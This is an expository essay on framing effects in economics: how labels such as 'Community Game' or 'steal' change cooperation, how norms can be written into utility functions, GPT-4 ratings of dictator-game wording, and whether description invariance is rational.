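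Mollerstrom and her co-authors prefer a model in which people are generous towards partners they believe to be generous themselves. A person's decision to cooperate is evidence of their generosity, but a computer's choice is no evidence about the partner who benefits from it. On this view, a label matters because it affects what people believe about their partner's character as well as their partner's next move.

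The second experiment tested whether players had cooperated to look good. This time the partner could see the game and the player's choice, though a computer still made the partner's move. The name again made no significant difference among 137 decision-makers. This result also counts against guilt aversion, because the partner could now have expectations that the player might disappoint.

In the third experiment, with 272 students, one player moved first and the other responded. Second movers stated what they would do after each possible first move, so they didn't have to guess what the other player would do. The name had no significant effect on second movers' choices, whether the first player cooperated (p = 0.48) or defected (p = 0.31). It also had no significant effect on first movers.

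The first experiment is the most convincing of the three because it compared the conditions directly and assigned students to them at random. The third had only about 68 second movers for each name, so by a rough calculation it could easily have missed an effect of 15 percentage points. Its participants all came from the Stockholm School of Economics, where the original effect was only about that large (21% versus 35%). They also played in 2009, and Mollerstrom notes that public criticism of greedy bankers may have changed how students responded to the words "stock market".

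The dictator game also removes the need to predict a partner's move. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) is an early version of the dictator-game study in which neither the game's name nor the verb made a detectable difference. Mollerstrom takes the lack of an effect as support for the view that labels help people coordinate. But even with no move to predict, guilt-averse dictators would respond to a label that changed what they thought recipients expected. So either the labels did not change those beliefs, or the dictators did not much mind disappointing recipients.

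If players expect more cooperation in the "Community Game", they must still think that the name affects somebody. Mollerstrom acknowledges that players may believe, rightly or wrongly, that other players' preferences depend on the label, or that other players believe this about each other. A widespread belief that people like cooperating under the community name could sustain the effect even if hardly anyone does.

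### One word in two universities

Unlike the experimenters in Stockholm, Dufwenberg and colleagues asked players what they believed. They ran a public goods game at the University of Bonn with 255 participants in groups of three. Each member could contribute up to 20 tokens to a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally, so every token contributed returned half a token to each member, including the contributor. A selfish player would contribute nothing. In the instructions, the experimenters called the task either "the experiment" or "the community experiment", and described the choice either as giving to the pot or as taking from it. After choosing, participants guessed how much the other two had contributed and what those two had guessed, and earned €20 for each guess that was exactly right.

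The frames clearly changed these beliefs. On average, participants expected the others to contribute about 8 tokens each in the giving version with the neutral label, and about 4 in the taking version with the community label. Contributions varied less between frames, but people generally contributed more when they expected more from others or thought that others expected more from them.

The community label lowered average contributions from 5.2 tokens to 3.5, contrary to the familiar result, though the evidence for this drop is moderate (p = 0.06 in a simple comparison and 0.03 in a regression). Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest that the German word for community, *Gemeinschaft*, acquired unpleasant political associations during the twentieth century, and that students at a large, anonymous university may have learned to expect little from their community. To test this, they repeated the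 giving versions with 48 students at St. Gallen, a small Swiss university with a strong community spirit. The two groups behaved similarly under the neutral label, but under the community label the St. Gallen students expected and contributed significantly more than those in Bonn.

The follow-up was small, and the universities differ in many ways. Still, it is hard to see how a fixed preference for the word could explain both results, whereas people's experience of their own communities could easily lead them to expect different things. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports a similar reversal in another experiment, where players contributed more to a repeated group task when it was called the "Wall Street" game than when it was called the "Community" game. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' first- and second-order beliefs.

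Frames may not work only by changing expectations. If they did, people with the same expectation should contribute the same amount under every frame. In Bonn, though, each extra token that people expected from others went with about 0.97 extra tokens of their own in the giving version with the community label, compared with 0.37 in the taking version with the same label. This difference could come from errors in measuring expectations, or the frames could have changed how people wanted to respond. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, measured players' general concern for others as well as their expectations. Both predicted cooperation, while the effects of framing itself were mixed.

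Psychological game theory also doesn't explain why a word produces a certain belief, only how someone with that belief will act. Dufwenberg and colleagues say that there is no comprehensive theory of how words produce beliefs, and their model could not have predicted that the community label would backfire in Bonn.

### Do people avoid letting others down?

The Bonn results fit both guilt aversion and reciprocity but don't distinguish well between them. Participants who expected a lot from others usually thought that others expected a lot from them, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.85. When Dufwenberg and colleagues put both beliefs into one regression, expectations about others' contributions were the better predictor in three of the four versions.

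Earlier evidence for guilt aversion came mostly from trust games. In one version, the first player can take a safe $5 or trust the second player, who then either shares, so that both get $10, or grabs $14 and leaves the first player with nothing. A guilt-averse second player shares if

$$10 > 14 - \theta E$$

where *E* is what the first player expected to get. An interesting feature of this game is that trust itself reveals something about *E*. A first player who cares about money and expected less than $5 would have taken the safe option, so a second player who reasons this way will share whenever θ is above 0.8.

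A promise to share should strengthen the effect by raising *E* further. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this in a similar game by letting players send messages and asking second players what they thought the first players expected. As the theory predicted, promises encouraged trust and cooperation, and people who thought their partners expected more were more likely to share.

But this correlation may arise because the choice shapes the belief. People who have decided to share may assume that sharing is normal and that their partners therefore expected it. To avoid this problem, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, asked the first players what they expected and told the second players the answers before the second players decided. They found almost no relation between these expectations and what the second players did. Battigalli and Dufwenberg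 object that the second players knew their partners had not been told what would happen to their answers, and so may have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding.

Later work suggests that an average near zero might reflect two opposing groups. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015) studied people who like to exceed others' expectations. These people give more when the recipient expects less, because even a small gift is then a pleasant surprise, while guilt-averse people give less. In a mixed population the two tendencies can cancel out, even though nearly everyone is responding to expectations.

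Vanberg (2008) questioned whether promises work through expectations, since people may keep a promise because they gave their word. After the players in his experiment exchanged messages, he gave some of them new partners and told only the person who was about to decide. The new partner might still be expecting a share, but the person deciding had promised that partner nothing. If people keep promises out of guilt over disappointed expectations, the switch should make little difference. It did make a difference, which supports a direct preference for keeping one's own promises that need not depend on beliefs.

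Vanberg varied who had made a promise to whom, but he did not separately vary what people expected. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied expectations in an experiment, and Di Bartolomeo and colleagues (2019) varied both. In their 2020 survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg say that some studies support the explanation based on promises, others support the one based on expectations, and the debate continues. They also say that most, but not all, tests of guilt aversion report support for it. Dufwenberg helped develop the theory and run several of the tests, so the survey is not a neutral assessment, but it does describe the main objections. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) review the evidence on guilt aversion alongside evidence on reciprocity and other motives. They conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference, which could be true even if guilt played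 a minor part.

Labels change what people think their partners will do, or what sort of people they think their partners are, and cooperation changes with those beliefs. The evidence is therefore weaker that labels also work by changing what people think others expect of them, as in the invented dictator game.

### What a learner would get wrong

Suppose two learners try to predict what the invented dictator will give, after watching her give $4 under one label and $1 under the other. One records that she prefers to give $4 under the first label and $1 under the second. The other records that she gives what she thinks the recipient expects, and that she thinks the recipient expects $4 under the first label and $1 under the second. Both records fit what the learners saw equally well.

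Now suppose the dictator reads a survey in which recipients under the first label say they expect only $1, and she gives $1. The second learner predicts this correctly if it has the survey data, while the first still predicts $4. More observations of the same kind wouldn't have helped the first learner, because the label and the expectation had always changed together. It would need cases in which only one of them changed. The researchers who passed on recipients' expectations collected such data, as did those who let a computer choose the partner's move.

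A learner could make the same mistake with real labels. If it had seen only the American and Israeli experiments on the "Community Game", it would probably have inferred that people like to cooperate in a game with that name, and would have predicted the wrong direction for the label's effect in Bonn. Adding "in Germany" to its record would fix that one error, but would not let it predict how people in a close-knit German village would play, or a student who had just moved to Bonn from St. Gallen.

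A learner that acts on its conclusions can also change the expectations that led to them. If it notices that people give more under the first label and starts putting that label on every request for money, recipients will often see the label when people give little. They will come to expect less, and once dictators notice this, the label will stop increasing what they give. Some people may instead have a preference about the word itself, which would not fade in this way. They might, for instance, recoil from anything called stealing, whatever the other person expects. A learner can't tell from people's choices under two labels whether they care about the word or about what others expect.

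## How can norms and descriptions be written into a utility function?

If people care about the word "steal" itself, an economist can give each pairing of an outcome and a description its own utility. The result is a list of past reactions, which doesn't help predict how people will respond to an untested word. Economists have therefore looked for something that wording changes and that they can measure separately, usually a norm.

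### Paying people to guess the norm

An injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), add it to a player's utility as a second term:

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

Here π(*a*) is the money the player gets from action *a*, and *V* is the value they place on that money. *N*(*a*) is a rating of how socially appropriate the action is, from −1 to 1, and γ measures how much the player cares about such ratings. The norm applies to actions rather than outcomes, so two actions that lead to the same payments can have different ratings.

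In an invented example, a player can have $10 and leave another person with nothing, or split the money equally. She values each dollar at one point, her γ is 4, and people rate the equal split at 0.8. If the instructions call the selfish option "keep", people rate it at −0.4. Keeping is then worth 10 − 1.6 = 8.4 and splitting is worth 5 + 3.2 = 8.2, so she keeps the money. If the instructions call the same option "steal" and its rating falls to −0.9, it is worth only 10 − 3.6 = 6.4, so she splits, even though her utility function and the payments haven't changed.

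Giving up $5 is worthwhile only if γ times the gap between the two ratings is more than 5. The gap is 1.2 with "keep" and 1.7 with "steal", so switching to "steal" changes the choices only of people whose γ is between about 2.9 and 4.2. Everyone else makes the same choice under either name: people who care less take the money, and people who care more split it. A label can therefore leave most people's behaviour unchanged, even if everyone agrees that it makes the act sound worse.

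To measure *N*, Krupka and Weber recruited 199 people at universities in Pittsburgh and Michigan. The participants read about a dictator game, without playing it, and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters then picked an action at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in the session. A rater who wants the bonus should report what she thinks others will say rather than her own opinion. She can guess this only if people share some understanding of what is appropriate.

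Some raters read about a giving version of the game, in which the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. Others read about a taking version, in which both start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible final payments are the same in both versions.

| Final payments (dictator, recipient) | Average rating, giving version | Average rating, taking version |
|---|---|---|
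| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters disapproved more of ending up ahead by taking than by giving too little, and the difference was largest for moderately unequal divisions. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted more equal splits in the taking version. They also predicted that, among dictators who left the recipient less than half, a larger share would leave nothing in the taking version, because leaving nothing instead of a little reduced approval by less there.

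They tested this with 106 other students, who played for real money and privately put the recipient's share in an envelope. Excluding the few who gave more than half, 17% split equally in the giving version and 37% in the taking version. Among those who left less than half, 40% (16 of 40) left nothing in the giving version and 52% (16 of 31) left nothing in the taking version. This second difference could easily be due to chance in a simple comparison, although it was significant in a regression that controlled for class size.

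From these choices, Krupka and Weber estimated weights of 0.656 for each dollar and 1.858 for each point of *N*. At those weights, people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. With the ratings from the giving version in the formula, ending up with the whole $10 scores 5.07 and splitting it equally scores 4.90. With the ratings from the taking version, the scores are 4.89 and 5.01, so the equal split becomes the better option for a dictator with average weights.

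The two versions differ in more than wording, though, because in the taking version the recipient started with $5 in an envelope. The ratings show that people judge the same payments differently depending on how they come about, but not that changing the verb alone would have this effect.

In an earlier experiment, Lazear, Malmendier and Weber had let dictators take $10 and leave without the recipient ever learning of the game. The same raters gave this option −0.07, compared with −0.80 for playing the game and keeping the $10. That may be why some people who would share if they had to play prefer to leave.

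### Personal norms

A person may think something is wrong even though most people around her approve of it. In their review of these models, Capraro and colleagues imagine a vegan who knows that most people eat meat and can buy either a steak for $5 or a vegan meal for $10. If she believes that others find the steak at least as appropriate as the vegan meal, Krupka and Weber's function predicts that she will buy the steak because it is cheaper, however much she cares about norms.

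Capraro and Perc (2021) replace the injunctive norm with a personal norm, which is what a person believes to be right, whatever others think:

$$u_i(a) = v_i(\pi_i(a)) + \mu_i P_i(a)$$

*P*ᵢ(*a*) is how right player *i* considers the action, and μᵢ is how much *i* cares about doing what is right. Bašić and Verrina (2021) include both kinds of norm:

$$u_i(a) = v_i(\pi_i(a)) + \mu_i P_i(a) + \gamma_i N(a)$$

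*N* is again the injunctive norm, which is the same for everyone in a society, while *P*ᵢ differs from person to person. If the vegan values each dollar at one point, she buys the vegan meal when μᵢ times its moral advantage, as she judges it, exceeds the extra $5 plus any loss of others' approval.

Bašić and Verrina found that personal norms explained more of people's behaviour than injunctive norms in several anonymous games. When people chose in public, the two seemed to have a similar influence. Capraro reports that Catola and colleagues also found that personal norms explained more in an anonymous public goods game. So the right weight for each kind of norm may depend on whether others can see the choice, and a model fitted to private choices could mispredict public ones.

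Personal norms are also harder to measure independently than social norms, which strangers can report. Only the player can report what she thinks is right, and if she has just kept the money, she has a reason to say that keeping it was fine.

### Utility over descriptions

In *Language-based Games*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013) let utility depend on anything that a chosen formal language can express, instead of adding a term for norms. They call a complete description of the world in that language a situation. It is a set of sentences that can all be true together, and adding any other sentence would create a contradiction. If the language contains only "it's raining" and "it's not raining", there are two situations. A utility function gives each situation a number, so players can prefer one state of the world to another only if their language can describe the difference.

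In their opening example, Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will surprise her. The language needs one sentence for whether Bob proposes and another for whether Alice believes he will. These sentences and their negations combine to give four situations, and Bob's utility in each is as follows.

| | Bob proposes | Bob doesn't propose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice expects a proposal | 0 | 1 |
| Alice doesn't expect one | 1 | 0 |

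If the language could describe only the players' moves, Bob's utility could depend only on whether he proposed, as in ordinary game theory. In psychological games, the language also describes beliefs about moves, including beliefs about other people's beliefs, with exact probabilities. If Alice thinks a proposal has probability α, Bob's utility could be 1 − α when he proposes and α when he doesn't. This agrees with the table when α is 0 or 1 and fills in the values between. Psychological games can also represent guilt aversion, since it depends only on payments and expectations.

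A language can also be too coarse to express some differences. Suppose Alice thinks of prices in ranges, such as $290 up to $300 and $300 up to $310. A rise from $299 to $300 then matters to her, but a rise from $300 to $301 doesn't. If her ranges are wider for higher prices, she might drive an extra five kilometres to save $50 on a $300 suitcase, but not to save $50 on a $20,000 car. She can still understand the exact prices, because the language she uses to evaluate options may be coarser than the one she reads them in.

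Language-based games don't automatically violate description invariance. A situation contains every sentence in the language that is true in it. If the language treats "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die" as equivalent, every situation contains both or neither, so a utility function over situations can't distinguish between them. To model the effect of survival and mortality frames, a theorist has to assume either that the wording changes the language in which patients evaluate the operation, or that patients don't treat the two sentences as equivalent.

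In Bjorndahl and Halpern's later paper, *Language-based Decisions* (2021), people choose between descriptions, such as "make the minimum wage $15". This doesn't specify what else would change, so each person must fill in the rest. The paper also discusses an earlier model by Blume, Easley and Halpern, in which framing effects arise because the person deciding and the economist modelling them connect the same description to different events. On this view, someone who reacts differently to two descriptions may believe the descriptions refer to different things.

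### Rounding probabilities into words

Coarse language may also explain a well-known puzzle about risk, which the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. It involves two choices:

| | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice 2 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

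Most people choose 1a and 2b. Nobody who maximises expected utility can prefer both. Removing the 89% chance of $1 million that the options in the first choice share, a preference for 1a means that

$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.10\,u(\$5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(\$0)$$

and a preference for 2b means the reverse.

Capraro and colleagues show what could happen if people put these probabilities into words. Anything from 85% up to 95% is "likely", and they treat it as 0.9. Anything above 5% and up to 15% is "unlikely", or 0.1, and any smaller chance is "slight", or 0.025. They give $1 million a utility of 1, $5 million a utility of 3 and nothing a utility of −10. Option 1b is then worth

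$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.025 \times (-10) = 0.95$$

which is less than the 1 that a certain million is worth. In the second choice, 11% and 10% are both "unlikely", so the larger prize wins. With exact probabilities, 1b would be worth 1.09 and would beat 1a. The result comes from treating a 1% risk of getting nothing as if it were 2.5%.

This calculation has a flaw, because the weights in 1b add up to 1.025. In ordinary expected utility theory, adding 10 to every utility changes no choices. Here it makes 1a worth 11 and 1b worth 11.2, which reverses the preference. Dividing the weights by 1.025 makes them add up to one and solves the problem. On the original scale, 1b is then worth about 0.93, still less than 1a. So the explanation still works, but it needs a step that is missing from the published example. It also depends on the boundaries between categories, which Capraro and colleagues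 chose for illustration.

### Games without an equilibrium

An equilibrium requires players to have correct beliefs. Ordinary games with finitely many players and moves always have at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random, but language-based games may have none.

The surprise proposal shows why. If Alice's belief can be any probability, there is an equilibrium in which Bob proposes half the time, Alice thinks a proposal is 50% likely, and Bob is equally happy with either choice. But if the language can express only whether Alice is certain of a proposal, there is no equilibrium. If Bob is sure to propose, she is certain of it, so he would rather not. If there is any chance that he won't, she isn't certain, so he would rather propose.

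Bjorndahl and colleagues prove the same result for a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other is certain they will defect. The difficulty is that a player's utility jumps as soon as the other is even slightly unsure.

Rationalisability is a less demanding idea. A strategy is rationalisable if it could be a player's best choice given their beliefs, provided they also believe that everyone else chooses this way, that everyone believes this, and so on. The beliefs needn't be correct, so Bob can rationally propose if he thinks Alice suspects nothing, even if he is wrong. Every language-based game of this kind has a rationalisable strategy if each player's utility depends on a finite number of sentences.

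The guarantee fails if the list of sentences is infinite. Suppose Bob wants to propose only if Alice doesn't suspect it, doesn't suspect that he thinks she suspects it, and so on for ever. Bjorndahl and colleagues prove that in this case neither proposing nor staying silent is rationalisable.

Even where the guarantee holds, it may be of little use for predicting what people will do. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, every strategy is rationalisable, so the theory permits any behaviour. Capraro and colleagues describe finding a better way to solve such games as an open problem.

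### Emotions, norms and strategy

An economist also can't tell from a formal language which words will matter. In Capraro's LENS model, a linguistic description (L) triggers emotions (E) and suggests norms (N), and these together determine a player's strategy (S). For instance, the word "steal" might make a player feel ashamed and remind her of a rule against theft.

There is some evidence for each link. Capraro cites experiments in which people who recalled feeling angry were more likely to lie, while people who recalled feeling guilty were more honest. He also reports how positive or negative 567 Americans found the six verbs from the dictator-game experiment. Among the verbs for the generous act, "boost" scored 0.25, "give" 0.33 and "donate" 0.36. Among the verbs for the selfish act, "take" scored −0.32, "demand" −0.34 and "steal" −0.49. With the generous verbs, dictators gave more often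 when the verb was more positive. With the selfish verbs, they gave most often under "steal", the most negative, and about equally often under the other two. A word's emotional tone therefore helps with prediction only when combined with the action the word names.

In *Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable*, an essay on his book *The Economics of Language*, Capraro (2026) argues that wording is part of how people make decisions, not noise to be controlled away. He adds that economists used to find language too hard to measure, but that language models now let them measure it on a large scale.

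For now, LENS is a qualitative model. It has no utility function and no weights for emotions and norms, so it can't predict how much a new label will change behaviour, or what people will do when their feelings and norms conflict. Capraro describes making it quantitative as a major task for future research. Han and colleagues (2026) also note that the field lacks well-developed theories of framing effects.

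### Scoring the wording with GPT-4

The study in which GPT-4 rated dictator-game instructions is a step towards such a model. Capraro and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the average answer of 1,000 people in the experiment's country, and described each choice in the words of the original instructions. They combined the ratings of the three choices into one score, equivalent to

$$\Delta S = \max\left(h,\ \frac{h + e}{2}\right) - n$$

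where *n* is the rating for giving nothing, *h* for giving half and *e* for giving everything. If giving everything sounds no better than sharing equally, it costs more money for no gain in how the act sounds, so the formula ignores it. Otherwise both generous acts may attract people, and the formula uses their average.

The researchers used only papers with at least three versions of the game. They estimated the relation between Δ*S* and giving within each paper before pooling the results, so that differences between countries or age groups wouldn't distort the estimate. One of the 12 papers couldn't be used because its four versions all had the same score, so the pooled coefficient of 0.08 comes from the other 11.

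Dictators in the six-verb experiment couldn't share equally, so the natural score is *e* − *n*. This is 2.5 for "boost" and "donate", 3.0 for "give", 3.5 for "demand" and "take", and 5.0 for "steal". Each extra point is associated with about nine percentage points more giving, close to the pooled figure. But "boost" and "donate" have the same score, so the scores can't explain any difference between them.

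In one version of the experiments by Dreber and colleagues, calling the game "giving" or "taking" made no detectable difference to what dictators did, but GPT-4 rated the two versions differently. It rated an equal split at 5.40 in the "giving" game and 2.50 in the "taking" game, probably because it was rating a phrase about taking half. Its score for the whole game also fell, from 3.65 to 2.75.

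Capraro and colleagues tried three variations: they asked GPT-4 about Americans regardless of where the experiment took place, left out the number of people, and showed it all the versions from a paper in one conversation. The coefficients were 0.09, 0.08 and 0.08 respectively, although the interval for the second reached down to 0.00. The result therefore doesn't depend on one way of putting the question, but it might not hold with another language model or with human raters. Some of the published papers may also have been in GPT-4's training data, in which case its ratings weren't fully independent of the results.

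### Could any behaviour contradict these models?

The main objection to putting descriptions into a utility function is that the resulting theory can fit any result. If renaming the selfish option makes people give more, a theorist can assign the new name a lower utility, and if it makes them give less, a higher one. Norms don't solve the problem by themselves, since the theorist can always say that the new name changed the norm. Capraro and colleagues note in their review that many models of moral preferences are consistent with all the experimental patterns they discuss. For several models, though, they reach this conclusion by assuming that the norm is whatever people consider the moral choice, so the consistency is weaker support than it seems.

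Formal theories of choice over descriptions rule out some behaviour. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, prove that if people's preferences between described actions satisfy certain constraints, an economist can represent those people as maximising expected utility. Choices that violate the constraints would count against the theory. But the economist constructs the probabilities, the utilities and even the set of possible outcomes from those preferences, so there is little basis for predicting how people will respond to an unfamiliar description.

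Krupka and Weber give a better reply by measuring the norm without looking at the choices. They took their ratings from people who never played the game, and used only two weights to account for 22 options across its two versions. The dictators could have ignored the ratings, or cared about them in only one version. Krupka and Weber tested whether the dictators cared more about the ratings in one version than in the other, and found no significant difference.

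They also applied their method to older experiments. They estimated that people would pay $5.68 to act appropriately in the data from Lazear and colleagues, almost the same as in their own experiment, but only $2.67 in List's. They describe people's willingness to pay as fairly constant, but by a rough calculation, chance is unlikely to explain why List's figure is so much lower.

Economists can also separately measure γ, how much a person cares about norms. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had participants guide a stick figure past five traffic lights that turned red as it approached. Participants lost money for every second they waited, and those who waited longer also gave more in the dictator game. Measuring γ and *N* with different tasks leaves much less room to adjust the theory after seeing the results.

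Later studies support the rating method fairly well. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people reported much the same norms, which suggests that dictators don't bias their answers to excuse themselves. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study of 751 Americans, replicated the earlier finding that people consider taking less appropriate than giving when the final payments are the same.

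But Huffman and colleagues also found that about half of the people using Krupka and Weber's method misunderstood the task at first. In this method, people judge how appropriate an action is but earn money for guessing what others will answer, and those others are guessing too. Of the five methods compared, it produced the smallest gap between giving and taking. The largest gap came from people who just said how socially appropriate they found each action, and their ratings also best predicted what Krupka and Weber's dictators had done. Paying people did not significantly change the ratings. Huffman and colleagues warn that on controversial subjects, people who state their own view may say what sounds respectable.

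Measuring norms makes the theory testable, but it doesn't explain why a label changes them, so researchers have to collect ratings for every new label. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also proposed calculating norms from the payments alone. In their theory, the most appropriate outcome has the smallest total gap between what players get and what they could have got. This theory is easy to test, but it can't explain why "steal" and "take" have different effects when the payments are the same.

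Language models can rate new wording more cheaply, and a developer could use their ratings to decide which wording effects an AI system should respect. The system's target would then depend on another model's predictions of human judgement. Where those predictions are wrong, as they seem to be for "taking" half of the money, the system would learn a norm that people don't hold.

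## Is it rational to care how an outcome is described?

An economist can model how people respond to the word "steal" without deciding whether they should respond to it. Most decision theorists have held that they should not, unless the word conveys some further fact. On this view, rational choice requires description invariance, meaning that preferences stay the same when the same outcome is described differently, and framing effects are mistakes. If that is right, anyone who gives people what they want, framing effects included, is partly acting on those mistakes.

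### The case for invariance

Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, used the logicians' name for the requirement, extensionality.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) compares invariance, the principle that preferences shouldn't depend on how options are described, with the other principles behind expected utility theory. Allais's puzzle led many theorists to abandon the principle that people should ignore any possibility in which every option pays the same. Others gave up transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Their new theories still kept invariance, usually without mentioning it, because they described options as lists of payments and probabilities, which don't include wording.

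For Tversky and Kahneman, the person choosing judges whether two descriptions are equivalent. If she would, on reflection, regard them as descriptions of the same problem, they should lead her to the same choice. Someone who violates this principle, called invariance, therefore goes against her own judgement as well as an economist's.

They also show what a violation can cost. They gave 150 students two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and 73% did both. Adding up the results gives:

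| Pair of choices | 25% of the time | 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The popular pair is $10 worse whichever way the gamble turns out. Only 3% of the students chose the better pair, but all 86 of the other people who saw the gambles combined did. Nobody could defend the popular pair as a matter of taste. Still, the second group saw totals that the students had not worked out for themselves, so the difference may be due more to arithmetic than to wording.

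### Paying for a round trip

Another argument for invariance is that people who violate it are open to exploitation. Economists usually make this argument about transitivity, but it is easy to adapt. Suppose a patient has a booking for radiation. When she reads survival figures, having surgery instead is worth $100 to her. When she reads mortality figures, having radiation instead is worth $100. Measuring utility in dollars, and writing *S* for surgery, *R* for radiation, *f* for the survival frame and *g* for the mortality frame:

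$$u(S,f) - u(R,f) = 100, \qquad u(R,g) - u(S,g) = 100$$

Suppose a patient is booked for radiation. A broker describes radiation and surgery by their survival rates and offers to switch her to surgery for $60. She accepts. The broker then describes both treatments by their mortality rates and offers to switch her back for another $60. She accepts again and now has her original booking and $120 less. If her utility did not depend on the wording, she could not have agreed to both trades, because surgery would have to be worth at least $60 more than radiation and also at least $60 less.

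The broker's scheme works only if she judges each offer by the latest wording and doesn't notice where the trades are leading. If she remembers the first trade, she can refuse the second without having decided which treatment is better. She then keeps her money, though her preferences still change with the wording. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give a simpler example of someone who never trades, so nobody can drain her money, but what she ends up with depends entirely on what she had at the start.

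Some framing effects even protect people from such schemes. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who already owned a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Someone who paid at most $3.12 for a mug and sold it for at least $7.12 would make money from any dealer who kept trading with her, even though the difference between the two prices looks hard to justify.

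The argument therefore applies to people who act on each new description while someone else writes the descriptions. It doesn't show that every response to wording is irrational.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

Two logically equivalent sentences can still tell a listener different things, because the speaker's choice between them can convey information. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that a framing effect is a sign of irrationality only if the frames are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which frame the speaker used.

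Speakers choose frames for reasons. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of the people with one black side reported how often the die came up black, compared with 36% of those with five. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected, and listeners seem to know this. In another experiment, participants saw one full cup and one empty cup and poured water from one to the other. They were more likely to hand over the cup that had started full when asked for "a half-empty cup" than when asked for "a half-full cup".

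An invented calculation shows how this could matter to a patient. Suppose half of all operations have unusually high death rates for their type. Doctors say "10 die" about 60% of those operations and about 20% of the rest, and otherwise say "90 survive". By Bayes' rule, a patient who hears "10 die" should put the chance that the rate is unusually high at

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 75\%$$

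If she hears "90 survive", the chance is 33%. A high rate is a good reason to ask about other surgeons. If she has no alternative and trusts the 10% figure, the inference gives her nothing to act on.

This defence works best when someone describes a single figure in two ways, as with beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat". It is less clear whether it covers the disease problem, a choice between a certain result and a gamble. Sher and McKenzie gave people the full facts of that problem, asked which programme they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble, so a listener could learn something about a speaker's preference from the wording. But people generally described the gamble by both its good and its bad result, unlike the original experiment,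 and Sher and McKenzie say they don't know how much a listener could learn from the original wording. Their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* also leaves open how flexibly listeners use such cues.

A listener can draw a natural inference and still be misled. In an experiment from *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. Half read that "girls do as well as boys", which suggests that boys set the standard, and half read the reverse. Among participants who did not name these sentences as an influence on their judgement, 77% said boys were naturally more skilled after reading the first version, compared with 35% after the second. People who did better on a separate test of spotting such implications were also more likely to favour the group treated as the standard, so understanding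 a real feature of English led them away from the report's finding.

Even where the defence succeeds, it does not support language-based preferences. The patient cares about surviving, and she treats the wording as evidence. If she learned that her doctor had chosen between the sentences by tossing a coin, the wording should stop affecting her choice.

### Dividing outcomes more finely

A defender of framing effects can instead deny that the outcomes are the same. In the 1990s, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished between a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, and a comprehensive outcome, which includes how it came about. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would like the most comfortable chair but doesn't want to be the person who rushes to take it. If the host leads her to it, she sits down happily. She ends up in the same chair either way, but she has good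 reason to prefer being led to it.

Comprehensive outcomes, which include how a result comes about, account for people's refusal to lie for money or to take what another player earned. They don't explain why people choose differently under the survival and mortality frames, because the operation, the deaths and the way the deaths come about are the same in both.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome considers how finely people may distinguish between outcomes. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, which frightens him, and staying home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering. These preferences seem circular. Maurice can reply that staying home when the alternative was Rome is a different outcome from staying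 home when the alternative was mountaineering.

If everyone may redefine outcomes whenever they like, transitivity no longer rules anything out. Three options give three pairwise comparisons. Labelling each option with the alternative it was compared against gives six outcomes, each of which appears in only one comparison, so the preferences can never form a cycle. Filipović discusses this danger in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* as a general problem for attempts to save the principles of decision theory from counterexamples. Description invariance has the same problem, since nobody could violate it if the description counted as part of the outcome.

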